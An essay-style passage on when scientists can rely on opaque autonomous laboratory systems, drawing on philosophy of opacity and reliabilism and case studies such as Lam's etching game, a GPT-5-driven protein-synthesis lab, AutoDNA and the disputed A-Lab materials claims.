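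Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, objects that nobody knows what counts as an epistemically relevant element. If the relevant elements of PoLARIS's 12-hour run are the 120 recipes and their scores, a patient user can know them all, and the campaign isn't opaque. If they are the individual multiplications inside the surrogate, she can't know them all, but it's hard to see why she would need to. Beisbart proposes instead to grade a method's opacity by how hard people find it to learn, and to understand, why it gives the results it does. This definition seems better for autonomous experimentation systems because a Gaussian process can become gradually more opaque as variables are added, and Thompson's circuit counts as highly opaque even though it has only 32 working cells.

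Both definitions leave open when people may rely on an opaque process. Durán and Formanek answer with a version of reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. In an example they borrow from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, if a reliable espresso machine made today's good cup, tomorrow's will probably be good too, but a good cup from an unreliable machine doesn't support that prediction. The drinker needn't know how the machine works. Likewise, they argue, researchers may believe a computer simulation's results without inspecting its steps if the simulation is reliable.

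They list four sources of evidence that it is:

- verification and validation, which means checking that the software solves its equations correctly and that its results match measurements
- robustness analysis, which means checking whether differently built models give the same result
- the history of successes and failures of the methods used
- the judgment of experts

They consider expert judgment weak on its own and verification and validation stronger, but they offer no way to measure the difference. For robustness, they cite a comparison of two simulations of an epidemic in Italy. One represented individual people, while the other divided the population into connected groups. The two agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, but the simpler one had 5% to 10% more of the population falling ill. Such agreement is some evidence that a result is right, although the two simulations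 had the same starting conditions, and models that share a wrong input can agree on a wrong answer.

Durán and Formanek require that evidence of reliability itself come from reliable methods, and admit they can't say where this chain ends. Any theory of knowledge has this problem. A more serious objection in the laboratory is that reliability carries over only to similar situations, and the purpose of an autonomous experimentation system is to try things unlike those already tried. If an optimizer has done well in 20 campaigns on perovskites, that is good evidence about the next perovskite and much weaker evidence about a polymer. To say how much weaker, someone has to know which differences matter, and the record alone may not show this. Thompson's circuit, for example, had a perfect record on its original patch before he moved it. Durán and Formanek concede that a method with a good history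 in one domain may be unreliable in another.

The objection limits their account but doesn't refute it. A user may need only a partial understanding of what performance depends on, as the investigators had when they found the reset in Thompson's circuit. She can also add to the system's record by testing it under new conditions.

### Finding ideas and justifying them

Duede thinks opacity matters much less when scientists use a model's output to decide what to investigate than when they offer the output itself as a finding. He calls these the contexts of discovery and justification, terms philosophers of science have used since Hans Reichenbach in 1938.

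One of his two cases comes from the mathematics of knots. Mathematicians suspected a link between a knot's geometry and an algebraic quantity called its signature, but had only a vague idea of what it might be. They trained a neural network to predict the signature from geometric measurements, and it was right about 78% of the time, against 25% for chance. They checked which inputs affected the accuracy most and narrowed the search to three measurements. They then guessed a formula, constructed knots for which it failed, revised it, and proved the revised version. The proof doesn't depend on the network, so nobody has to understand the network to accept the theorem.

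His other case concerns earthquake aftershocks. On a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best existing theory scored 0.583 at predicting where aftershocks would occur, and a neural network scored 0.85. The researchers compared the network's maps with known physical quantities and found three that explained nearly all of the variation in its predictions. The network's results persuaded them that a better theory existed, but the support for the improved theory comes from that theory's own physics and predictions.

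Duede argues that when the output is itself the finding, a good test record usually falls short of the justification most disciplines demand, and that at present only transparency could fill the gap. Reliabilists such as Durán and Formanek think a sufficiently well-supported record can be enough. If Duede is right, a recipe that the surrogate predicts to be best but nobody has made can't count as an established result, however often the surrogate has been right before.

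His distinction fits Bayesian optimization well in one respect. Once an instrument has measured a recipe, the claim that this recipe gave this brightness doesn't depend on the surrogate, so the chemist can ignore the surrogate's opacity.

*From Hallucination to Reliability* (2025) raises the main difficulty, arguing that discovery and justification are often intertwined because scientists also use track records and theoretical expectations to judge which ideas are reliable enough to pursue. A chemist who can do only a dozen runs has to care how reliable the suggestions are before testing any. Discovery and justification also mix at the end of a campaign. The belief that few untried recipes would beat PoLARIS's winner rests on the surrogate's forecasts and on trials that the software chose, so the surrogate's opacity matters there too. The knot theorem had a proof that was completely separate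 from the search. Most laboratory claims have no test that independent, and a claim that nothing better exists may have no test at all.

### Relying on experts, and feeling that one understands

Scientists relied on work they couldn't follow long before software did any of it. The philosopher John Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that a person can have good reason to believe something without having the evidence for it, as long as she has good reason to think an expert has that evidence. Big physics collaborations depend on this kind of trust, since no member could do or check all of the work. By this argument, a chemist may be no less justified in relying on an optimizer she can't follow than in relying on a crystallographer whose work she can't follow.

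Hardwig's chain of trust is hard to extend to neural networks because it ends with somebody who has the reasons. Humphreys notes the parallel between divided scientific work and computation, but says that the sources of opacity are "very different". In a collaboration, each piece of the work has a person who can explain it, answer questions about it and lose their reputation over it. The designers of a neural network can explain how they trained it, but neither they nor anyone else has the reasons for a particular output. Hardwig's argument works better for a Gaussian process, because a statistician can vouch for the formula and recompute the forecast.

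Lisa Messeri, an anthropologist at Yale, and Molly Crockett, a psychologist at Princeton, worry that people who use AI can fall under three illusions, which they describe in *Too Much Trust in AI Poses Unexpected Threats to the Scientific Process*, a Scientific American interview about their *Nature* paper. The illusion of explanatory depth is thinking you understand something because someone in your community does. The illusion of exploratory breadth is thinking you are examining more than you are. The illusion of objectivity is assuming that an AI tool has no standpoint, or that it represents every standpoint. Crockett calls autonomous "self-driving" laboratories the culmination of training scientists to "deny our humanness".

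The illusion of exploratory breadth is a hazard with these systems, because someone who hears that software searched billions of recipes for the brightest one can easily forget that it made only 120. Messeri and Crockett also warn of monocultures, in which many researchers use the same tools and so share the same errors. Shared errors weaken the reliabilist argument too, because the successes of ten laboratories using the same optimizer are less independent than they look.

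Yet a false feeling of understanding doesn't make a result false. A chemist can be wrong about why a recipe works and still be justified in using it, if she has measured the product often enough. The examples in the interview are people using search engines and students using AI assistants, so we can infer little from them about how often users of self-driving laboratories have these illusions. The illusion of explanatory depth, as Messeri defines it, arises just as readily when the knowledge is a human colleague's. The illusions do the most damage when a user goes beyond what she has measured, for instance by choosing her next project based on an explanation she only thinks she has.

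### A system with rules people can read

A team at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, including Ross King, made part of its system readable. *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge* (Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, a laboratory that studies yeast. The team started with about 60,000 facts about yeast from curated databases, each in a form that software can reason with. A method called inductive logic programming then searched the facts for patterns and wrote the patterns as 735 explicit rules.

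One rule picks out yeast strains with reduced resistance to lithium in 0.1 M lithium chloride. To connect rules like this to chemistry, the software fitted a linear regression, which estimates how a strain's amino acid levels vary with the rules it satisfies. Strains that satisfied the lithium rule tended to contain less of the amino acid arginine, which suggested that extra arginine might restore their resistance. The regression produced 1,933 hypotheses of this general kind.

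Language models were first used at this point, to design the experiments and turn them into machine-readable protocols that stayed within the laboratory's limits. Robots grew the yeast and instruments measured its growth and chemistry. People prepared stock solutions, moved some plates and files, and reviewed the proposed experiments for safety. A database stores every query to the language models and every response.

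A yeast biologist can therefore read the lithium rule and dispute it before anyone runs an experiment, which she couldn't do with a neural network's weights. She might argue that a pattern across mutant strains doesn't show that feeding arginine to yeast will help. The language model's part is still opaque, since the database records its answers but not what produced them. This opacity is easier to tolerate because the hypothesis doesn't depend on the language model and people can read the protocol.

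Even when each piece of information is readable, there can be so much that nobody reviews it all. In Wik's *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (2026), Ievgeniia Tiukova, one of the researchers, says, "It is too much information for a human to analyse". At a minute each, the 1,933 hypotheses would take about 32 hours to read, which is tedious but possible, while the 60,000 facts would take 1,000 hours.

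Being able to read a rule also doesn't make it true. Brunnsåker and colleagues report tests of nine hypotheses, each with a prediction about how a nutrient would affect the yeast's resistance to some stress. The effect went in the predicted direction in three, went in the opposite direction in three, and was inconclusive in three. (For one of the opposite results, the predicted sign conflicts with the wording of the hypothesis, so the number of successes could be four.) The lithium hypothesis was among the inconclusive ones. Arginine built up in the cells as predicted but had no clear effect on their resistance.

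The three successes look solid, though limited. In each, a comparison with a control substance indicated that the effect was specific to the nutrient. In one, arginine made caffeine more toxic to yeast, and more strongly than alanine, the control. In another, aminoadipate partly rescued yeast from formic acid. The software had proposed that hypothesis based on the results of an earlier experiment in the same project. It also predicted that aminoadipate would build up inside the cells, but the measured level fell. People could use the measured rescue effect now, but its cause is still unknown, even though they can read every step that led to the hypothesis.

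## When are the machine's suggestions better than an expert's?

A chemist has little reason to rely on a system she can't follow unless it does better than she would. Testing this is expensive, because a fair comparison requires giving both the same problem and budget and repeating the search enough times to rule out luck. Few laboratories will pay for that. Lam Research, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, avoided this expense by running the comparison in a simulator.

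### Engineers against algorithms

*Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* (Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues, 2023) describes a game in which players had to find a plasma etching recipe that would cut a deep, narrow hole in a layer of silicon dioxide with an electrically charged gas. A recipe set 11 parameters, including the pressure, the gas flows and the wafer temperature. The simulator returned six measurements and a picture of the hole's cross-section, and all six measurements had to meet the target. Each recipe cost $1,000 and each batch another $1,000, based on actual laboratory costs, and the player who reached the target at the lowest cost won.

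Six process engineers with PhDs took part, three with more than seven years of experience and three with less than one. They reasoned from what they knew about plasmas, changed only one or two parameters at a time in 95% of their choices, and sent an average of four recipes per batch. They improved quickly at first, then slowed down as they struggled to get all six measurements right at once. The senior engineers spent about half as much as the juniors for the same progress. The winner was a senior engineer who spent $105,000.

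They competed against three versions of Bayesian optimization. Each version began with 32 random recipes and then chose one at a time, using the measurements but not the pictures. Because luck affects such searches, Kanarik and colleagues ran each version 100 times, stopping a run if it reached $105,000 without success. Only 13 of the 300 runs beat the expert, and 11 of those used a Gaussian process as the surrogate model. They let one run of another version continue past the limit, and it met the target at a cost of $739,000.

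The algorithms started with no information about etching, while an engineer knows roughly how more oxygen changes the hole. Testing every combination of a low and a high value for each parameter would take 2,048 recipes, and the algorithms had 32. Most candidates were therefore far from any data, and the acquisition function had little basis for ranking them.

The cost rule also put the algorithms at a disadvantage. Their recipes were run one at a time, at $2,000 each, while engineers who sent four at a time paid $1,250 each. Bayesian optimization can suggest several trials at once, so the algorithms may have lost partly because of how the organizers set up the comparison.

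### Human first, computer last

Kanarik and colleagues then had an algorithm take over from the best engineer. They cut the engineer's recorded game at one of five points, labeled A to E, and gave the algorithm all the results up to that point, along with parameter ranges that the engineer had narrowed. The algorithm made every choice from then on. The table gives the share of runs that beat $105,000, with the engineer's spending included in the cost of the shared runs. The figures for random guessing are estimated from the odds that a single recipe meets the target.

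| Starting point | Random guessing | Linear surrogate | Tree-based surrogate | Gaussian process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | under 0.2% | under 1% | 2% | 11% |
| Engineer's ranges and results up to A | 13% (ranges only) | 20% | 43% | 42% |

Random guesses within the engineer's ranges would win slightly more often than the best algorithm did without those ranges. Much of the engineer's contribution was therefore knowing which values to rule out.

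Handing over at point A was still more likely to raise the cost than to lower it. At point C, the Gaussian process version reached the target for a median total of $52,000, just under half of what the engineer had spent alone. *Big data, little data, and virtual twins* (Gottscho, 2024), a slide deck by one of the paper's co-authors, gives the collaboration a 99% success rate. Handing over later than C raised the total again, because the engineer's extra recipes cost money without helping the algorithm much.

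The algorithm probably did better near the target because the parameters interact strongly there. An engineer who changes one or two parameters can fix one measurement and spoil another, while the algorithm can adjust all 11 together if its surrogate model has enough nearby data.

The halving of the cost comes from comparing a single game by the best of six people, at $105,000, with the median of 100 runs, at $52,000. The organizers also found the best handover point by trying all five, which a real laboratory couldn't afford to do. With other engineers, the cost also fell and then rose as the handover came later, but the size of the saving depended on the pairing.

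### What the simulator leaves out

Lam's staff built the simulator from physical equations and measured relationships, and adjusted it until it qualitatively matched real etching data. Gottscho calls it a "cousin" of the real process in his slides, and the simulated environment "is not precisely predictive", according to the abstract of an APS conference talk, *Human-Machine Collaboration in Semiconductor Process Development*. This imprecision matters less for the contest, in which everyone used the same simulator, than for the lessons drawn from it. But simulation is much cheaper. According to Gottscho, a real recipe takes half a day and costs $1,000, while a simulated one takes eight minutes and costs 11 cents.

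In a factory, wafers differ, reactors drift and instruments make errors. Kanarik and colleagues left this variation out because it would have made the results hard to interpret, and the simulator's scatter was only about 2 nanometers. Real noise can mislead a surrogate or an engineer, so it could give either one the advantage, and it could move the best handover point. A simulator also can't include an effect its builders didn't know about, like the one behind Thompson's evolved circuit, so an etching recipe that does best in the simulator could fail on a real wafer.

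### When chemists have already listed the options

An earlier contest, reported in *Bayesian reaction optimization as a tool for chemical synthesis* (Shields, Stevens and colleagues, 2021), compared Bayesian optimization with expert chemists and engineers, who chose reaction conditions in an online game linked to real laboratory experiments. The researchers, from Princeton and the drug company Bristol-Myers Squibb, had collected a large set of results for a palladium-catalysed reaction. On average, the algorithm needed fewer experiments than the people did, and its results depended less on which data it had at the start.

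One likely reason for the difference is that chemists had put together the set of options in the chemistry game, so the optimizer never had to search conditions that no chemist would consider. In the etching game, the algorithms had to start without the engineer's ranges, and a random recipe drawn from those ranges had about 90 times better odds of success. The standards also differed. Shields and colleagues compared their algorithm with people's average performance, while Kanarik and colleagues compared theirs with their best engineer, and an algorithm can beat the average player but lose to the best one.

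So the two results are compatible, and neither shows that optimizers are better than experts in general. The designer of the chemistry software told Princeton Chemistry that he had tried to let chemists add what they know about a reaction, and that human expertise would always be valuable in some cases.

Both contests predate the current language-model planners, which have the general chemical knowledge that the etching algorithms lacked. MacKnight and Regio's 2025 replay of recorded reactions suggests that this knowledge helps, but they compared language models with Gaussian processes, not with chemists.

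### Language models against a published record

The largest recent campaign concerns cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins outside living cells in a mixture of cell contents (the lysate), a DNA template and many reagents. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to an automated laboratory run by Ginkgo Bioworks in Boston to find the cheapest way to make a gram of a green fluorescent protein.

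GPT-5 designed plates that each held 78 mixtures in four copies. Software rejected designs that the robots couldn't carry out, and the yields from the others went back to GPT-5 for the next round. Six rounds took six months and tested 29,527 mixtures, and the whole project tested about 36,000. The cheapest recipe cost $422 per gram of protein, compared with $698 for the previous record, published in 2025 by Olsen and others from Michael Jewett's laboratory at Stanford. The new recipe also made 27% more protein per liter. In Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*, Jewett says "it's a pretty big deal."

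People still wrote the robots' protocols, prepared and loaded the reagents, and changed some stock solutions so that the machines could dispense them more accurately. They also bought reagents that GPT-5 suggested. After the third round they improved the lysate and switched to a different DNA design, and for the fourth they gave GPT-5 internet access, data-analysis tools and the record-holders' paper. Costs and yields then improved sharply, but because so much changed at once, nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from GPT-5's choices.

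People also fixed the amounts of the two most expensive ingredients, lysate and DNA, which made up more than 90% of the record recipe's cost. The new recipes used less of both, with lysate at 25% of the volume instead of 30% and DNA at 5 nanomolar instead of 8.7. By the paper's figures, this change alone would have cut the record recipe's cost from $698 to about $560 per gram if its yield had stayed the same, which is about half the reported saving. But using less lysate and DNA could easily have lowered the yield, and GPT-5's mixtures raised it, so GPT-5 may deserve credit for making the smaller amounts work.

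There is better evidence that GPT-5 contributed useful knowledge. Before it saw the record-holders' paper, it suggested several ingredients critical to the record, including ribose and cheaper building blocks for RNA. The paper first appeared on August 1, 2025, six days before OpenAI released GPT-5, so GPT-5 is unlikely to have learned about these ingredients from it, though it could have got the ideas from older papers.

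Smith and colleagues compared the recipe with published figures, not with what a chemist or another optimizer could find in the same number of trials. With 29,527 mixtures to test, a simpler method might also have beaten the record. The campaign is good evidence that GPT-5, a large automated laboratory and a skilled staff can together find a cheaper recipe, but much weaker evidence that GPT-5 chooses better than an expert would.

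AutoDNA, a system built at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, automates more of the work. According to *AIは、実験室でどこまで働けるか* (中村, 2026), *Nature* published the work on November 4, 2026. Given a typed request, the system's language-model agents search the literature, plan the procedure, write code for more than 20 kinds of instrument and revise the plan based on the results. People restock supplies and maintain the machines.

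The preprint *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how AutoDNA's agents tuned a method that uses an enzyme to build DNA one letter at a time. The agents compared two washing buffers, added a detergent and raised the concentrations of the enzyme and some other ingredients. When the yield passed 98%, they tried to shorten the reaction, but stopped when the yield fell. On an eight-letter test strand, the final procedure added each letter successfully 97.7% of the time on average, which Wu and colleagues call comparable to an earlier result optimized by hand.

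Small differences in this number matter because the losses compound. At 97.7% per letter, about 10% of 100-letter strands would come out complete, compared with about 27% at 98.7%. The agents could also read earlier published research, as any newcomer to the field would. Matching a published result this way shows that the system can do skilled work without an expert choosing each step, but not that its suggestions are better than the expert's.

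### Faster or cheaper than what?

Freedom Bunker's *China's New 'AutoDNA' AI Lab Needs Humans For Just Two Chores* (2026) repeats the *Nature* paper's claim that AutoDNA ran concurrent protocols 3.2 times faster. The preprint's similar figure, 3.6, comes from one search that took 399 minutes when the software merged overlapping procedures and would have taken 1,435 minutes if the same machines had run them one after another. This comparison measures the time saved by combining steps, which a good technician would also do, and not how well the system chooses experiments.

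In the etching game, how well an algorithm appears to perform depends heavily on the baseline. One algorithm spent $739,000, which was seven times as much as the best engineer but about 45 times less than random guessing would cost. About one random recipe in 33,000 meets the target, so guessing would cost around $33 million on average, even without batch charges. (These odds are rough, since they come from about one success in 35,000 samples.) A paper that compared this algorithm only with random search could truthfully report a huge saving, even though no engineer should use random search.

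A published record is a more demanding baseline, but comparing a new recipe with a published one mixes differences between recipes with differences between laboratories. Smith and colleagues took the record recipe's yield, 2.39 grams per liter with a standard deviation of 0.28, from Olsen's paper. If the true yield were one standard deviation higher, the record recipe would cost about $628 per gram and the saving would be 33% instead of 40%. Noise in that one measurement therefore can't account for the whole improvement.

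The container matters more. One of the new recipes beat the record's yield by 27% in 2-milliliter tubes and by 188% in plates with 384 tiny wells, where oxygen is scarcer. The cheapest recipe made 3.04 grams per liter in tubes but only 0.29 in those plates, slightly above the record recipe's 0.25. Smith and colleagues mention a commercial kit that lists at $800,000 per gram. The new recipe would be nearly 1,900 times cheaper, but they say the two costs aren't directly comparable.

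Claims about time need the same care. Scientific American reports that the 40% saving came after two months and more than 36,000 tests. According to Smith and colleagues, the whole project took six months, and the two months covered only the last three rounds.

"Humans are our benchmark," Kanarik says in Semiconductor Engineering's *Balancing AI and engineering expertise in the fab*. A working expert is usually the most useful comparison for someone deciding whether to rely on a system, but the expert needs to resemble the person the system would replace or assist. In the etching game, a junior engineer would have been much easier to beat, but nobody knows how often the algorithms would have beaten one, because the organizers stopped them at $105,000.

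### Which conditions favor which side

An expert has the greatest advantage when each trial is expensive, the range of possibilities is wide and there is little data. Kanarik and colleagues expect that with more parameters, human knowledge would matter more and the best point to hand over to the algorithm would come later. When a process already works and only needs retuning, such as when a factory moves it to another machine, they think the algorithm may be the better choice almost from the start. Relaxing the target could instead favor the engineer, who might finish before reaching the slow stage where the algorithm helps.

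The machine also needs a score, and a protein that glows provides a clear one within a day or so. Briefly's *Automated robot 'scientists' spark debate over the future of lab work* notes that autonomous laboratories struggle with tasks that take dexterity, and reports that some researchers think they may not be useful for experiments without a clear measure of progress. In those experiments, an expert's judgement may be the only measure available. Even with a score, it is hard to predict which designs will do well. In three rounds of the protein campaign, a second language model acted as a senior scientist and graded GPT-5's designs before the robots ran them, and the best recipes came from both high-graded and low-graded designs.

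Language-model planners have probably reduced the expert's early advantage. GPT-5's first designs, made without any experimental data, already produced some protein, which Joy Jiao of OpenAI calls "somewhat surprising" in Scientific American. But that first round used 7,502 mixtures, which would have cost $7.5 million at the etching game's price of $1,000 per recipe. A planner that starts well with thousands of cheap trials may still start worse than an expert when the budget covers only 50.

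Kanarik and colleagues don't yet know how to identify the best handover point in advance. One usable signal may be the point where the engineer's progress flattens, which Gottscho's slides label the "Inflection of Frustration". An engineer whose last few batches have brought no improvement risks little by letting the optimizer pick the next few. She would then have to tolerate recipes that change many parameters at once and sometimes look like steps backward, because stepping in too early could cost more than letting the search run.

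## What can go wrong without anyone noticing?

The etching game suggests that an engineer should sometimes let an optimizer run without stepping in, but this is safe only if somebody would notice when its results go wrong. The best-documented case where this is in doubt is the A-Lab, a self-driving laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory that makes inorganic powders such as metal oxides and phosphates. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reported that the lab had made 41 "novel compounds" out of 58 targets in 17 days. Outside chemists argued that none of them was new. In early 2026 the team published a correction that lowered the count to 36 and no longer called the compounds new to science.

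The targets came from the Materials Project, a database of calculated crystal structures. Szymanski and colleagues kept compounds that were calculated to be stable, or nearly so, and were missing from the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database, the main catalogue of known crystals. They removed compositions that appeared in a large collection of published recipes or in a handbook of inorganic substances, and compounds that would react with air. They picked 58 of the remaining 146 compounds, choosing ones with easily available ingredients.

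For each target compound, software trained on published recipes proposed up to five recipes. Robots mixed the powders, heated them for four hours, ground the product and measured it. If no recipe gave a powder that was more than half target compound, an adaptive algorithm proposed new ingredients and temperatures based on what had formed so far. Recipes modeled on the literature produced 35 of the 41 compounds, so the adaptive algorithm accounts for only six.

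### How the A-Lab judged its own success

The A-Lab relied on X-ray diffraction. Crystals scatter X-rays strongly at certain angles, which show up as peaks in the measurement. The angles depend on how the atoms are spaced, and the height of each peak depends on which atoms sit where. A powder that contains several substances produces all their peaks at once, and they often overlap.

A neural network first identified the substances in the powder. The team trained a separate network for each target on simulated patterns of the target and of known crystals containing the same elements. The A-Lab had no measured pattern of the target, so the simulation started from its calculated structure. Such calculations overestimate a crystal's volume by about 4% on average, which shifts the peaks, so another model corrected the volume first. To read a pattern, the software ran the network 100 times, each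 time with half of its connections switched off at random. It took the most common answer and used the share of runs that gave that answer as its confidence.

A second program then performed a Rietveld refinement, which adjusts a model of the sample (the proportions of each substance, the spacing of the atoms, the size of the grains) until the calculated pattern matches the measured one. This gives an estimate of how much of the powder is target. If that was more than half, the A-Lab stopped working on the compound. The program had learned by trial and error, rewarded for reducing the mismatch and penalized for taking too many steps without improvement. According to the supplement to the corrected paper, the team trained it on eight patterns, all from samples of one compound, a lithium manganese oxide, and evaluated it on three mixtures of two other substances. When its fit was poor, people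 took over the analysis.

Neither program was likely to reveal that the target was the wrong explanation. The network can only choose from the substances in its training set, which always include the target. The refinement finds the best settings for the model it starts with, even if a different set of substances would fit better. Because the refinement starts with the network's answer, agreement between the two programs is much weaker evidence than agreement between two independent analyses.

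### The argument that nothing was new

*Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024) covers 43 compounds, made up of the 41 in the A-Lab's headline figure and two that its staff made by reheating failed samples. The A-Lab's own analysis classed 36 as successes and seven as partial successes, in which the target made up less than half of the powder by weight. The headline figure included all seven, although they missed the A-Lab's own threshold.

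In 35 of the 36 successes, Leeman and colleagues, who work at Princeton and University College London, found at least one of four errors.

| Error | Successes affected, out of 36 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The calculated pattern fits the measured one very badly | 18 | KMn₃O₆, where the fit misses major peaks |
| The analysis used a different structure from the predicted one | 8 | Mg₃NiO₄, predicted as ordered but fitted as disordered |
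| No evidence shows the predicted arrangement of atoms, and a known disordered version exists | 24 | MgTi₂NiO₆ |
| The identification is correct, but the compound was already known | 3 | MgTi₄(PO₄)₆, which battery researchers had studied by 2012 |

The most common error comes from atomic disorder. In an ordered crystal, each element has its own positions, but in a disordered one, two elements share positions more or less at random, as sodium and potassium do in a mixture of their chlorides. The Materials Project lists only ordered structures, because its calculations can't represent a position that is half one element and half another. So when chemists already know a disordered compound, the database may contain an ordered version of it that looks like an undiscovered material.

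In the case of Mg₃NiO₄, a diffraction pattern can distinguish the predicted ordered compound from a random mixture. If the nickel and magnesium atoms were ordered as predicted, the pattern would have an extra peak near 21 degrees, and the A-Lab's pattern doesn't have one. The spacing of the atoms also fits a random mixture. It is 4.214 ångströms (ten-billionths of a meter) in pure magnesium oxide and 4.172 in pure nickel oxide, and it changes almost in proportion as one metal replaces the other. The A-Lab's powder measured 4.203, about a quarter of the way from magnesium oxide to nickel oxide, as expected for one nickel atom to every three of magnesium. Leeman and colleagues conclude that the powder is an ordinary mixture of the two oxides, which chemists have studied for decades.

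For other targets, the X-ray pattern can't show whether the compound is ordered or disordered. Five of the claimed compounds contain lead, antimony and a further metal, and a Spanish group had reported disordered versions of all five in 1985 and 1986. In one of them the further metal is tin, which has 50 electrons to antimony's 51. X-rays scatter from electrons, so swapping tin and antimony barely changes the pattern. The calculated patterns for the ordered and disordered versions are almost identical, so a better refinement program wouldn't have helped.

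Only one of the 36, CaFe₂P₂O₉, had none of the four errors. It was also one of the best examples of adaptive choice. The first recipes produced intermediates that had little tendency to react further, so the algorithm found a route that avoided them and reached a yield of 75%. But in 2023 mineralogists described a natural mineral with the same composition, crocobelonite. The A-Lab's team says this happened after it submitted the paper, so it could not have known. The synthesis was real and the recipe may be useful, but the compound wasn't new by the time the paper came out.

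Leeman and colleagues had to reconstruct the data from the published graphs and say that their own fits aren't definitive, but their case doesn't depend on proving what each powder is. They argue that anyone who claims a new material has to show that known materials explain the evidence less well, and that looking only for signs of the target isn't enough. This standard seems right, especially when the catalogues have around 200,000 entries. It is also harder to automate, because someone has to supply the list of known alternatives, and many disordered compounds are missing from the catalogues.

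### What the correction settled

In the *Author Correction*, Szymanski and colleagues report that they re-analysed the diffraction patterns by hand. They first removed one compound, Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈, because it had been in the training data by mistake, which left 57 targets and 40 reported successes. They confirmed 36 of these and called four inconclusive, because known substances could explain the patterns too. The success rate fell from 71% to 63%. (These 36 aren't the same set as the 36 that Leeman and colleagues examined, which included the two compounds finished by hand and left out the partial successes.)

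The corrected paper, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, reports that the team looked for other known phases that could account for the peaks, compared the fits, and found a satisfactory one for each of the 36 only when the target was included. This analysis improves on the original because it tests alternatives, and outside reviewers assessed it. It doesn't show that the samples were pure, and the team acknowledges that many contain prominent byproducts.

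In the correction, Szymanski and colleagues also say they meant that the materials were new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. The original paper did define its targets as "new to the lab", but in the same sentence the team reported that, to the best of its knowledge, 52 of the 58 had no previous synthesis reports. Readers could therefore reasonably take "new" to mean new to science. PubMed Central's copy of the corrected paper still has a one-line summary that credits the A-Lab with 41 novel compounds.

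The supplement now lists earlier reports of the same or a closely related composition for 44 of the 57 targets. If we count the four inconclusive compounds and the two finished by hand as successes, the A-Lab made 38 of those 44 targets, but only 4 of the 13 without an earlier report. The likely reason is that a compound somebody has already made is certain to be makeable, while some of the others may exist only in the calculations. The recipe software wasn't copying the earlier reports, because it hadn't seen them. Whatever the reason, the 63% success rate is weak evidence of how the A-Lab would do on chemistry nobody has tried, which is what it was built for.

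The two groups still disagree about what counts as making the target. Szymanski and colleagues count a disordered version as a success if it has the same overall composition and crystal structure, because the calculations couldn't have predicted the disorder. Under this rule Mg₃NiO₄ is still a success, but Leeman and colleagues consider the same powder a known material that the software misidentified. Much of the dispute is therefore about definitions, and both sides could agree on where every atom is and still disagree on how many targets were made. But Leeman and colleagues also think half of the fits they examined were too poor to support any identification, while the correction defends most of the identifications.

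Gerbrand Ceder, who runs the A-Lab, answered an early version of the criticism in December 2023. According to Chemistry World, he offered further data in support of the compounds but granted that "a human can perform a higher-quality refinement on these samples", explaining that his team aimed to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. That aim is reasonable for an experiment in automation, but a chemist who wanted to use one of the 41 compounds would have needed the better analysis, and the paper's count did not show which identifications were doubtful.

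### Faults that raise an alarm and faults that don't

The A-Lab's robots worked well. Over a year and a half and 2,455 samples, about 3.9% of tasks hit an error, and nearly nine in ten of those errors were mechanical, such as an arm failing to pick something up. Broken crucibles destroyed about 0.5% of the samples. These faults are hard to miss. *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026) describes how the line halts when a rack jams or a powder spills at night, and a graduate student gets an email and a Slack message, then logs in from bed to look through the cameras.

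No such alarm goes off when the software misidentifies a powder. The A-Lab records a success and stops working on that target. A misidentified intermediate could do more damage, because the A-Lab keeps a database of which ingredients react and what they form, and uses it to skip recipes whose outcome it can infer. This can cut the number of recipes by up to 80%. One wrong entry could therefore rule out a good recipe without a test, and the record would look like that of an efficient search. Szymanski and colleagues note that the algorithm keeps running when it can't fully characterize the products, only less efficiently. There is no evidence that a wrong entry made them miss a compound, but this would be hard to detect from the published results.

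The failure was in interpreting the measurements and defining novelty. The definition of novelty had little to do with autonomy. People chose to count a compound as new if it was missing from certain databases, and a team working by hand with the same rule could have made the same claim. Autonomy mattered because the system made 41 claims in 17 days, and correcting them took more than two years. The problem could grow. Google DeepMind has predicted up to 2.2 million new stable crystals, and Leeman and colleagues noticed similar neglect of disorder in the small part of that list they looked at.

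### Bad samples that look like good results

The A-Lab's software may have misread its samples. An optimizer can also go wrong when the instrument reads every sample correctly but some samples aren't fit to measure.

*More trustworthy Bayesian optimization of materials properties by adding humans into the loop* (Tiihonen, Filstroff and colleagues, 2022) studies perovskite films, the light-absorbing layers in a type of solar cell. An earlier campaign had varied the proportions of three ingredients to find a film that survives heat, humidity and light. Perovskite films turn from dark to yellow as they degrade, so each film was scored by its total change in color during an aging test, with lower scores being better. The results had two promising regions. Films in region A were good and stable. Films in region B scored almost as well, but many were poorly made, which invalidated their stability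 measurements. For instance, a film that is already yellowish when the test begins would have less color left to lose, so it could score well without being stable.

Tiihonen and colleagues replayed the search on a model of those results, 25 times with 100 trials each. Ordinary Bayesian optimization often settled on region B. They then added a second model, fitted to the researchers' quality grades for photographs of the original films, to stand in for a human inspector. The software used this model only where the stability score was changing quickly and nobody had graded a similar film, and it lowered the acquisition score of recipes likely to give bad films. With this help, the search got closer to region A in 15 trials than the ordinary search did in 100, while checking about 5% of the samples.

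Users usually monitor such a search by tracking the best score found so far, and by that measure all the methods did about equally well. The progress curve would have looked normal even as the search converged on a bad recipe. Repeating the best-scoring trial might not have exposed the problem either, because a composition that makes poor films will probably make another poor film with another good score. Noise settings don't help because they allow for random scatter, and this error is systematic.

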